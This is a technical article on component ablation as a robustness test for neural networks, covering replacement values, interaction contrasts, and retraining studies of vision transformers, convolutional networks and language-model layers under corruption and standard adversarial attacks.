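# Component ablation as a robustness test for large language models

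## What an ablation measures and what robustness means

In component ablation, an experimenter removes or switches off one part of a neural network to find out what it contributes, measuring how much worse (or occasionally better) the network then performs. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its performance when its inputs differ from the clean text on which developers usually test it. By comparing the effects of the same ablation on clean inputs and on damaged or hostile ones, experimenters can learn which parts the model's robustness depends on. Researchers now apply this test to large language models, which are networks that produce text by predicting one piece of it at a time.

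### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Before the first layer, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The split depends on exact spelling. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, while the misspelling "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". The extra letter changes the length of the sequence as well as its content, so every later part of the network receives a different input.

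The model then looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A position encoding supplies the order of the tokens. Older designs add a position vector to each embedding at the start. Many newer designs use rotary encodings, which act inside the attention computation of every layer. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out that in the open model GPT-J, these encodings never enter the running sum of vectors that the layers build up. An experimenter can ablate the position encoding in the older designs by deleting the added vector, but with rotary encodings has to disable an operation in each layer.

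That running sum is the residual stream. It holds one vector per token position, and each layer adds its output to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a modern layer in four steps:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

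Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$. Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before the next computation. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, also called the feed-forward sublayer, processes each position separately. It is a small two-layer network, and researchers call the values between its two layers neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for each vocabulary item, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token.

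Because each layer only adds to the stream, an experimenter can delete one term and still have a vector of the right shape for the next layer. To skip layer $s$, Csordás and colleagues set $h_{s+1}$ equal to $h_s$. (BERT and other older models normalise after the addition, so their layers do not separate as neatly.) The deletion also affects all later layers, since they now compute on a changed input. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, they skipped layers while the model processed a few school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers added to the stream, while skipping one in the second half had little influence on later layers but affected the final prediction just as much. A score after an ablation thus combines the loss of the component's own output with every change downstream, including self-repair, where other components make up for part of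 the loss.

### Ablation before and after training

In medicine, ablation means the removal of tissue. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) credits Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, with bringing the word to technical systems in the 1970s. His reason was that even the engineers who design every module of a system often do not know how much each one contributes. The method requires that the system still work to some extent without the removed part. If the system fails completely whichever part the experimenter removes, the ablations cannot rank the parts by how much they contribute.

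In machine learning, "ablation study" refers to two kinds of experiment. Researchers who introduce a new model usually train it again without some component and compare the two trained models. Others disable a component of a trained model without retraining it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens this practice to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer the function of a brain region from the deficits that follow damage to it. The experimenter must replace the component's output with something else, such as zero, an average, or the value from another input.

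Retraining without a component shows whether a model can learn the task without it, since the remaining parts can learn to compensate during training, whereas ablating a trained model shows how much that model relies on the component. The two results can differ, as they do for DETR, a transformer that finds objects in images, with an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that proposes the objects. When its developers removed all the encoder blocks before training, average precision fell by only 3.9 points, while taking predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the trained decoder to be more sensitive than the encoder. They zeroed a random half of the weights that feed the encoder's attention, repeated this over 100 random choices, and found that the accuracy of the predicted boxes fell by 39 points. The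 same treatment of the decoder attention that reads the encoder's output lowered it by 26.

The 3.9 and the 39 use different metrics, and the two experiments ablated different things, so the comparison supports a claim about ranking at most. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting values to zero can disrupt a network in ways that never occur in normal operation, so part of the 39 may reflect that disruption.

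In work on ablation, "robustness" often means that a network still works after parts of it are damaged. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some internal representations were redundant, which made the network fairly resistant to losing parts. Resistance to bad inputs is a separate property, since a network could lose many neurons without much harm and still fail on a misspelt word.

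### Corruption, distribution shift and adversarial input

A corruption is a change to the input, such as a typo, a scanning error or a deleted word, that was not chosen to defeat the model. Tsuji and colleagues asked language models to name the word that fits a dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The corrupted version of that definition reads "a youneg s5wan".

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. It can occur even when no input contains a mistake. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a translation system trained mostly on news articles and then used on social media comments, where the language is less formal. The same work notes that the definition is too broad to be of much practical use as it stands, since any difference would count.

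To find an adversarial input, an attacker's program tries many small edits and keeps one that makes the model fail. For example, altering one letter of "good" in the review "this was a good movie" might make a sentiment classifier label the review negative, although any reader would still see praise. The edit has to leave the right answer unchanged, so *HotFlip* (2017), an early method for finding such edits, restricts the swapping of whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" would also flip the classifier's output, but the new output would be correct.

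Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference between corruption and attack into formulas. Their subject was image classifiers. For a model $f$, an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and corruptions $c$ drawn from a set $C$:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

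Corruption robustness is a model's average performance over corruptions, with common ones counting for more. Adversarial robustness is its performance under the worst change $\delta$ within a budget $b$, which for text would limit the number or kind of edits. A model can score well on the first measure and badly on the second, because an input that causes failure may be rare among random typos but easy to find by searching. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) defines both measures using the set of all inputs the model gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted input falls outside this set, and adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input has no member of the set within a given distance.

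Some researchers instead measure stability, which is how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from resistance to the worst attack. Stability does not require a correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong word for the clean and the misspelt definition is perfectly stable.

Researchers use the terms for different kinds of robustness inconsistently. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) classes noisy prompts under adversarial robustness. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) counts differences in grammatical errors, dialects and speakers as natural distribution shift, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) proposes treating attacks as another kind of shift. Looking at how the experimenters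 made the inputs is safer than relying on these labels. For example, Tsuji and colleagues made typos by inserting random characters, but they placed them in the words that mattered most to the prediction, according to the gradients of a small model. This is harsher than ordinary mistyping but still much milder than searching for inputs that make the model fail.

### Critical, protective and damage-carrying components

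A claim that some component is a model's "fragile part" can mean three things, and each calls for its own measurement.

- A critical component is one whose removal lowers performance on clean and shifted inputs alike. The experimenter ablates it and checks for a loss on each kind of input.
- A protective component is one whose removal costs more on shifted inputs than on clean ones. Finding it takes four scores, for the intact and the ablated model on both kinds of input, because the claim concerns the difference between two losses.
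- A damage-carrying component is one through which a corrupted input causes errors. Here the experimenter looks for an improvement in the answers to corrupted inputs, either after removing the component or after activation patching, which copies its value from a run on the clean input into the corrupted run.

Models may differ in whether they have a component that carries the damage. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of questions altered without changing their meaning, activation patching recovered 43 of 60 answers in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B.

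If removing a component improves performance on corrupted inputs, that improvement needs to be compared with the effect on clean inputs, because some components do harm there too. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes errors in balancing brackets to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested models that combine attention with a second kind of sequence-processing component. In one of them, Falcon, switching off the second kind raised the score on uncorrupted questions from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, by 4.1%.

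### The interaction contrast

Researchers began testing design choices in combination soon after Newell introduced ablation. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) tested every combination of four choices in a speech system on 60 simulated utterances. One choice was whether to use context checks when setting priorities. Some of the choices interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on another. A robustness test should likewise cover every combination of component (present or ablated) and input (clean or shifted).

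Write $S$ for the score of the intact model and $S^{-k}$ for its score without component $k$. The interaction contrast is the loss on shifted inputs minus the loss on clean ones:

$$I(k) = \big(S_{\text{shifted}} - S^{-k}_{\text{shifted}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{clean}} - S^{-k}_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Each bracket is a causal effect, the change in performance when an experimenter intervenes on one factor and leaves the rest alone. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) defines such effects for image models, where the factors are conditions such as lighting and exposure time. When the factors are components, the contrast is the difference between two such effects.

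In a hypothetical example, an intact model correctly answers 80% of clean questions and 60% of corrupted ones, and an experimenter removes three components, one at a time.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Loss, clean | Loss, corrupted | Contrast | Retained, clean | Retained, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 60 | | | | | |
| Without A | 78 | 40 | 2 | 20 | +18 | 97.5% | 66.7% |
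| Without B | 60 | 45 | 20 | 15 | −5 | 75% | 75% |
| Without C | 79 | 66 | 1 | −6 | −7 | 98.8% | 110% |

Component A is protective. Removing it lowers the score by 2 points on clean questions and 20 points on corrupted ones, so a developer who tested only on clean questions might cut it to save computation and miss the larger loss. Component B is critical because removing it causes heavy losses on both kinds of question. Component C is damage-carrying because the model answers more corrupted questions correctly without it, while clean performance barely changes.

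The contrast alone does not distinguish B from C, because their values are close (−5 and −7). Only the separate losses show that removing B does harm while removing C helps. The contrast also equals the growth in the gap between clean and corrupted scores. Removing B narrows that gap from 20 points to 15, so a study that reported only the gap could present removing B as a gain in robustness, even though the model had become worse on both clean and corrupted inputs.

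The result for B also depends on the scale. Removing B lowers performance by more points on clean inputs than on corrupted ones. As a ratio, the interaction disappears, because the model keeps exactly 75% of its performance in both conditions, whereas A's protective role appears on both scales. One would expect B's ratio to stay constant if a quarter of the questions the model can answer needed B, whether or not they contained typos, since a quarter of 80 is 20 and a quarter of 60 is 15. Counting errors gives a third pattern, in which clean errors double from 20 to 40 while corrupted errors rise by three eighths, from 40 to 55. A difference in points measures the practical effect per hundred questions, and a ratio is the better guide to whether the component has anything to do with corruption.

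Published comparisons have the same problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, on their averaged measure, the image classifier ResNet-50 made about a quarter fewer errors on corrupted images than the older AlexNet. But ResNet-50 was also much better on clean images, and the advantage disappeared once they subtracted each model's clean error.

The typo experiment resembles case B. Tsuji and colleagues picked the 0.5% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that responded most specifically to typos, and set their outputs to zero. They expected a marked loss of accuracy on misspelt definitions and none on clean ones. Accuracy fell from 100% to 84% on clean definitions and from 86% to 73% on misspelt ones, so the contrast is −3 points and retention is 84% and 85% respectively. On this evidence, the neurons contribute to accuracy but do not specifically protect against typos,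 and the researchers concluded that they also do general grammatical work. Each experiment was run only once, and the researchers note that their selection method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos have disturbed.

The limits of the scoring scale can produce a contrast by themselves. If removing a component took the invented model to zero on both kinds of question, its contrast would be 60 minus 80, or −20, which reflects only the intact model's scores. Statisticians call this a floor effect, and it is a risk with hard tasks. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, scores on the maths test GSM8K fell to 0% under nearly all ablations of whole groups of components, so typos could not have lowered them further. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is near 25%. A smaller ablation or easier questions can keep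 scores above the floor.

Accuracy at the top of the scale also causes problems. Tsuji and colleagues kept only definitions that each model already answered correctly, so clean accuracy started at 100% and could only fall, while accuracy on misspelt definitions could rise or fall. When they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same model, clean accuracy fell to 98% and typo accuracy rose to 87%, which is again a contrast of −3, even though these neurons have no known connection to typos.

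## Training the same model with one component changed

Tsuji and colleagues switched off neurons in a model that Google had already trained. A developer who is still choosing a design can instead train several versions of a model that differ in one component, then test each on clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs.

Retraining measures a different effect from ablating a finished model. Let $\theta_A$ be the weights that training produces for architecture $A$, let $A^{-k}$ be the same architecture without component $k$, and let $S$ be the score on some set of inputs:

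$$\text{ablating the trained model:}\quad S(A,\theta_A)-S(A^{-k},\theta_A)$$

$$\text{retraining:}\quad S(A,\theta_A)-S(A^{-k},\theta_{A^{-k}})$$

Retraining lets the remaining weights adapt, so a developer can use it to learn whether a component is worth building in, but not which part of an existing model is weak.

Retraining avoids having to choose a replacement value for a missing output, but each variant requires a full training run. Two runs of the same design also differ a little because they start from different random weights, so the experimenter has to repeat both variants before drawing conclusions from a small gap between them. The variants should share training data, length of training and approximate size. The experimenter also has to rerun any attack on each variant, because an input that works against one may not work against another.

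Researchers worked this design out mainly on image classifiers, between 2021 and 2024.

### Changing one part of an image transformer

*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) compared two image transformers of similar size, PVT-Small and DeiT-S. Both classified 79.9% of clean images correctly, but under attack PVT-Small got 26.6% right and DeiT-S 40.7%. The two designs differ in several ways, so the researchers took DeiT-Ti, a smaller relative of DeiT-S with 5.7 million parameters, and trained variants of it with one component changed each time.

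DeiT-Ti cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each square as a token. The training images came from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under two attacks, FGSM and PGD. The last column gives the error score (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corrupted photographs.

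| Variant of DeiT-Ti | Clean | FGSM | PGD | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| No position embedding | 68.3 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 82.4 |
| No classification token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 70.0 |
| Convolutional feed-forward network | 73.9 | 31.9 | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Local attention | 69.1 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 76.9 |
| Tokens-to-token embedding | 74.9 | 25.4 | 4.7 | 69.6 |

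FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a weak attack that takes a single step. It computes how the model's loss $J$ would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM's single step works well if the loss rises in a straight line away from the original image. If the loss curves, FGSM can miss a damaging change nearby, making the model look more robust than it is. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time. Mao and colleagues used five steps, which is still a short attack.

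Removing the position embedding lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on clean images and 6.5 points under FGSM, an interaction contrast of +2.6. The model without it kept 95% of its clean accuracy but only 71% of its attacked accuracy, so position information is protective whether the loss is measured in points or as a proportion. Corruption error also rose, and accuracy on a set of sketches fell from 20.3% to 12.0%. The researchers attribute this to the model needing positions to recognise shapes, which survive when an image's texture changes. The kind of position encoding mattered much less, with FGSM accuracy between 21.5% and 22.3% for all four kinds they tried.

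The classification token is an extra vector processed with the image tokens, and the classifier uses only its final value. Averaging all the output tokens instead left clean accuracy almost unchanged (+0.2 points) but raised FGSM accuracy by 6.1 points and nearly doubled PGD accuracy. Corruption error barely changed. A developer who tested only clean or corrupted images would have had little or no reason to care about this choice.

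The variant without the classification token was trained separately and may have learned different features throughout, so its results don't show that the token carries the damage in the original DeiT-Ti. Locating that damage would require intervening on the original model.

Local attention restricts each token to a window of nearby tokens. Mao and colleagues judged it harmful to robustness based on the FGSM result. But the variant lost 3.1 points on clean images and 1.3 under FGSM, keeping about 95% of the baseline's accuracy in both conditions, which looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a specific weakness to attack. It did better than the baseline under PGD, 9.0% against 6.2%. Only the corruption result is clear evidence that local attention reduces robustness.

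With the tokens-to-token embedding, which lets neighbouring pixels interact before the first layer, the reversal went the other way. The model beat the baseline on clean images, corruptions and FGSM, but fell below it under PGD. Two of the five changes in the table therefore switch between beating and trailing the baseline when a multi-step attack (PGD) replaces a single-step one (FGSM). Mao and colleagues noted the embedding's reversal and recommended testing on several benchmarks.

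The convolutional feed-forward network gave the most consistent improvement, helping in every column. It lets the MLP sublayer mix each token with its neighbours.

The researchers combined the changes they liked into a new model. They adopted the convolutional feed-forward network, dropped the classification token, used a convolutional embedding for the patches, reduced the resolution in the last two layers and chose a new number of attention heads. They described the effects as "superimposed", meaning that the gains add up. Their figures support this for clean and corrupted images but not for attacks. Leaving aside the number of heads, the separate gains in clean accuracy total 5.9 points, and the combined model gained 6.2. On ImageNet-C, the separate reductions in error total 13.3, against a combined 12.9. Under FGSM, the separate gains total 18.6 points, but the combined model gained only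 12.5. Under PGD, it reached 11.7%, slightly less than the convolutional feed-forward network achieved alone. Changes that each help against an attack may do so in the same way, and testing them one at a time cannot reveal this overlap.

### The dispute over attention

By 2021 several groups had reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. Attention was an obvious possible cause, because it can draw on the whole image, while a convolutional layer computes each value from a small area of its input.

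In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because they set ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, against a transformer with about 86 million, and the two had been trained on different data with different methods. Bai and colleagues instead paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet. The two models were almost equally accurate on clean images, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

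DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both scored 0% under a strong attack at the usual strength, which would have hidden any difference between them. The researchers therefore used adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has altered. DeiT-S then classified 35.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, and ResNet-50 classified 26.4%. Next, the researchers changed only ResNet-50's activation function, replacing ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 35.5% as well, so the apparent advantage of transformers against this attack had come from their activation function, which any network can use.

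Changing the training data closed a second gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. Under an attack that pastes textured patches over part of an image, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into training images, and ResNet-50 had not. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, it scored 49.1%.

The gap remained on unusual and corrupted images. DeiT-S scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, against 3.2% for ResNet-50, and its error on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C was 48.0 against 57.9. Bai and colleagues tried different optimisers, learning-rate schedules and ways of altering the training images, but their best ResNet-50 reached only 6.3% on ImageNet-A and 52.3 on ImageNet-C. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not close the gap either. Adding transformer blocks to a smaller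 convolutional network helped somewhat, and the researchers credited the remaining advantage to "self-attention-like architectures".

That conclusion went further than the design allowed. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer swaps many components at once, including the way the network first divides the image and the number of normalisation layers. Two of the same researchers returned to the question in Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*. They trained every model of this size by the method developed for DeiT, kept the amount of computation close to that of DeiT-S, and gave convolutional networks three features of transformers other than attention:

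- The network starts by cutting the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
- Each convolution covers a wider area, in most cases 11 by 11 positions instead of 3 by 3.
- Each block keeps one activation layer and one normalisation layer instead of three of each.

The results below are for one of the four convolutional designs. Stylized-ImageNet contains pictures whose texture conflicts with their shape, and ImageNet-R contains renditions of familiar objects with unusual textures.

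| Model | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Convolutional network | 79.7 | 12.9 | 42.9 | 47.9 |
| With 16-pixel patches only | 77.9 | 17.0 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| With all three changes | 79.2 | 20.2 | 48.7 | 40.9 |

The modified network, which has no attention, beat DeiT-S on every shifted test. (These ImageNet-C scores are on a different scale from those of Mao and colleagues, who report an error of 54.6 for DeiT-S at nearly the same clean accuracy.) Patches alone lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points but improved all three shifted scores, so selecting for clean accuracy alone would have ruled them out. A more elaborate first stage built from small convolutions gave better clean accuracy than the patches but a higher corruption error.

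The effect of the third change, removing two of the three activation layers, also depended on the block design and on which activation was kept. Wang and colleagues found that keeping only the last activation gave 79.4% clean accuracy in one block design and 72.5% in another. Keeping the activation after the layer that widens the representation worked best, wherever that layer sat.

These experiments show that a network can reach this level of robustness without attention, but not that attention contributes nothing in DeiT, because no one removed it from DeiT while leaving everything else in place. Bai's position could still hold in a weaker form, in which combining information from distant parts of an image helps with corrupted inputs and attention is one of several ways to do it. This would fit with Wang and colleagues widening the convolutions to imitate the reach of attention, and with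 Mao and colleagues finding that corruption error rose when they restricted attention to local windows. But the local variant also did worse on clean images, so part of its higher error is not due to corruption.

### What counts as the same training

Identical training settings do not guarantee a fair comparison, because settings that work for one design can fail for another. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 image model designs with the same number of passes through the data and the same basic augmentation (random cropping, flipping and colour changes). However, they used a different optimiser for transformers, because training would have failed with the one used for convolutional networks.

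Their ranking was the reverse of Bai's, with convolutional networks doing better on natural corruptions and transformers doing better under attack. The training settings probably explain much of the disagreement. With the shared settings, the transformer ViT-B/16 scored 66.7% on clean images and 30.0 for robustness on ImageNet-C (higher is better on their scale). With settings developed for transformers, it scored 75.1% and 41.5. ResNet-50 scored 41.4 for robustness with the shared settings, so the gap between the two models disappears, although ViT-B/16 is larger. Adding only dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, raised the transformer's score from 29.9 to 40.5.

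A shared training method can therefore favour the designs it suits. Tuning the method for each design can also bias the comparison, because the experimenter may try harder for one than for another. Bai and colleagues reported results for ResNet-50 with the settings used for the transformer, DeiT-S, and with the best settings they could find for ResNet-50. DeiT-S did better on unusual images in both cases. This makes their finding about the size of the gap more convincing than their explanation for it.

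The choice of attack can also reverse a robustness ranking. Tang and colleagues found that ViT models were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM.

### Testing every design in a small family

Experiments that start from one baseline don't show whether a component would have the same effect in a different network. When the family of designs is small enough, researchers can test every design, as Paxton did with 16 versions of a speech system. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested all the designs in NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small image classifiers that other researchers had already trained.

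Each network in the collection repeats a unit called a cell, which has four points joined by six connections. Every connection performs one of five operations: a convolution over one position, a convolution over a 3 by 3 area, averaging, passing the values through unchanged, or passing nothing through. That allows $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, of which 6,466 are different in practice. One can look up what happens when only one connection's operation changes, for every combination of operations on the other five connections.

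Jung and colleagues ran four attacks and 15 kinds of corruption on all 6,466 networks. To separate the effect of arrangement from that of size, they compared the 408 networks with exactly two 3 by 3 convolutions and no smaller ones, which all have the same number of parameters. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. Most of the 20 best networks placed their convolutions one after another, and none had a convolution on the direct connection from the cell's input to its output. The researchers suggest that stacking convolutions improves robustness, but they present this as a first observation. Differences in clean accuracy may also explain part of the range, since a network that does poorly without an attack will also do poorly under one.

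The networks' rankings under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so an average over corruptions can hide that a component helps with noise but hurts with blur.

The collection also shows how misleading a weak attack can be as a test of robustness. Jung and colleagues used several search methods to look for the network with the highest FGSM accuracy. The best method found networks that averaged 69.1% under FGSM but only 23.2% under APGD, a stronger multi-step attack with the same limit on how much each pixel can change. The highest APGD accuracy in the collection was 54.0%.

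Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, retrained all 6,466 designs on attacked images. They compared the designs' rankings under the two training methods using a rank correlation, which equals 1 for identical orders and is near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean and PGD, ordinary training | 0.322 |
| Clean and FGSM, ordinary training | 0.891 |
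| FGSM and PGD, ordinary training | 0.487 |
| Clean and PGD, adversarial training | 0.985 |
| PGD after ordinary training and PGD after adversarial training | 0.382 |

With ordinary training, the designs' ranking under FGSM attacks was similar to their ranking by clean accuracy and only loosely matched their ranking under PGD attacks. A design that resisted PGD after ordinary training did not necessarily resist it after adversarial training, so a component's measured benefit may not hold under a different training method.

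Two features of the data make these correlations look more extreme. At the attack strength Wu and colleagues used, networks with ordinary training may score so close to zero under PGD that their ranking is largely noise. The 0.985 correlation covers the entire collection, including many networks that are poor at everything, and the agreement was weaker among the best designs.

The project's roughly 58,000 training runs took about 107,000 GPU hours and covered three datasets and three random starts for each design. Each run took under two hours because the networks were small and the images were at most 32 by 32 pixels.

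### Language models

Language-model developers use the same design to decide what to build, often measuring success by loss on ordinary text. In *2Mamba2Furious*, for example, Mongaras and Larson (2026) studied Mamba-2, a state-space layer that summarises the preceding text in a state of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Mamba-2 replaces attention and needs less memory on long texts, but nobody had separately tested the value of several of its parts.

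The researchers took a Llama 2 model of about 300 million parameters and replaced its attention with linear attention, a simpler form that needs less compute. They then added the parts of Mamba-2 one at a time and trained each version on web pages. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token.

| Added to linear attention | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.13 |
| Multiplicative gate | 3.13 |
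| Direct path for the values | 3.11 |
| Convolution over two tokens | 2.93 |
| Decay mask, original form | 2.98 |
| Decay mask, revised form | 2.88 |

The decay mask, which gives earlier tokens less weight, made the largest difference. It lowered the loss from 3.13 to 2.88, which reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of about 23 equally likely tokens to about 18. Mongaras and Larson also compared two kinds of normalisation, which had similar losses (3.03 and 3.06) when the rest of the layer was the same.

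These losses were measured on text of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show how the variants handle typos or attacks. The gate may still affect robustness even though it doesn't appear to help on this text. Removing the classification token from DeiT-Ti also made almost no difference to clean accuracy, but it changed accuracy under attack by 6 points. Testing whether the gate is protective would require running the trained variants on damaged text as well, which takes far less compute than training them.

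Some components are difficult to change alone. To test whether a tokenizer makes typos more harmful, a developer could train a variant that reads text as bytes, roughly one per letter in English. The misspelling "youneg" would then differ from "young" by one inserted byte, instead of turning one token into two. But the same text would take several times as many positions, and the embedding table would shrink from many thousands of entries to a few hundred. The developer can give both models the same amount of text, the same computation or the same number of parameters, but generally not all three. The losses also have to be converted to a common unit, because one is measured per token and the other per byte.

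Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar difficulty. They contain many alternative MLP sublayers, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, can match such a model's total size or its computation per token, but not both. A misspelling might cause errors in a mixture-of-experts model by sending a token to different experts, which cannot happen in a dense model. A fair test of this possibility would need comparisons with a dense model of the same total size and with one that uses the same computation per token.

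Position encodings are easier to isolate. A developer can train variants with different encodings on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the limit Mongaras and Larson used, and test them on longer texts, so that the shift is in length. The test questions should require information from equally far back in the short and long texts. Otherwise, the task will also be harder in the long texts.

Training time limits all of these experiments. Mongaras and Larson list seven features of Mamba-2 with two to four options each, which makes 384 combinations, though some cannot work. Training each one from three random starts would take more than a thousand runs. When the researchers found that a bug had skipped the final evaluation of their models, they left the results unchanged because repeating the experiments would have taken "months of retraining".

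For this reason developers run ablations on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones. The researchers used a version with 700 million parameters to check whether their final design scaled. Robustness may not scale as predictably as loss. Tang and colleagues found that larger image models were usually more robust than smaller ones of the same design, but models in one family, EfficientNet, became less resistant to attack as they grew. The larger EfficientNets also take larger images, which may be the cause. A component that protects a small language model might therefore have a smaller or larger effect in a large one.

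Comparing released models avoids the cost of training, but brings back the problem that Bai and colleagues found in the early work on transformers. In *Fragile Reasoning*, for example, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B responded very differently to activation patching. Those models differ in tokenizer, training data and later fine-tuning as well as in architecture, so the result cannot show which difference explains the different responses. A pair of released models can support a claim about a component only if their developer trained both on the same data by the same method and changed little besides that component.

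## Removing or damaging parts of a trained model

An experimenter can switch off one component of a trained model or damage that component's weights, while keeping everything else the same. Neither method requires training, so one person with one graphics card can test every layer of a small model.

### What to put in a component's place

The replacement value, which stands in for an ablated component's output, can affect the result more than the loss of the component does.

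The simplest way to ablate a component is to replace its output with zero, which shows how the model performs when the component adds nothing to the residual stream. But the component may never output zero in normal use. Suppose one number in a head's output always lies between 9 and 11. The later layers adapted to a value near 10 during training, so a zero gives them an input outside the range they were trained on. The model could then fail badly even if the variation between 9 and 11 carried no useful information.

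*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) describes a few internal values that can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. These values hardly change with the input, and the models need them as constant offsets. Zeroing the component that produces such a value removes the offset. It also makes the other values that later layers receive larger, because each sublayer first normalises the residual stream, and the huge value no longer scales the others down.

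Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes the part that varies with the input, so it tests whether the model needs the information the component draws from each text. The average can still be a value the component never produces. For example, if a head outputs about −5 for half of the inputs and about +5 for the other half, its mean is close to zero.

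Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it had on another input, chosen at random. This tests whether the model needs the component to respond to the current input specifically. The replacement is always a value that the model actually produced, but it carries information about the other input. Counterfactual ablation reduces this problem by using a second input that differs from the first in only one respect, such as the names in a sentence.

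An identity skip, which passes a layer's input through unchanged, tests whether the model can do without the whole layer. It is the same as zeroing everything the layer would have added to its input, and it has the same drawbacks.

The last option is a constant chosen to do as little harm as possible. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

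where $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is the output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. The question here is how well the model could do without any information from the component. No formula gives $a^*$ directly. The researchers behind *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models, start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

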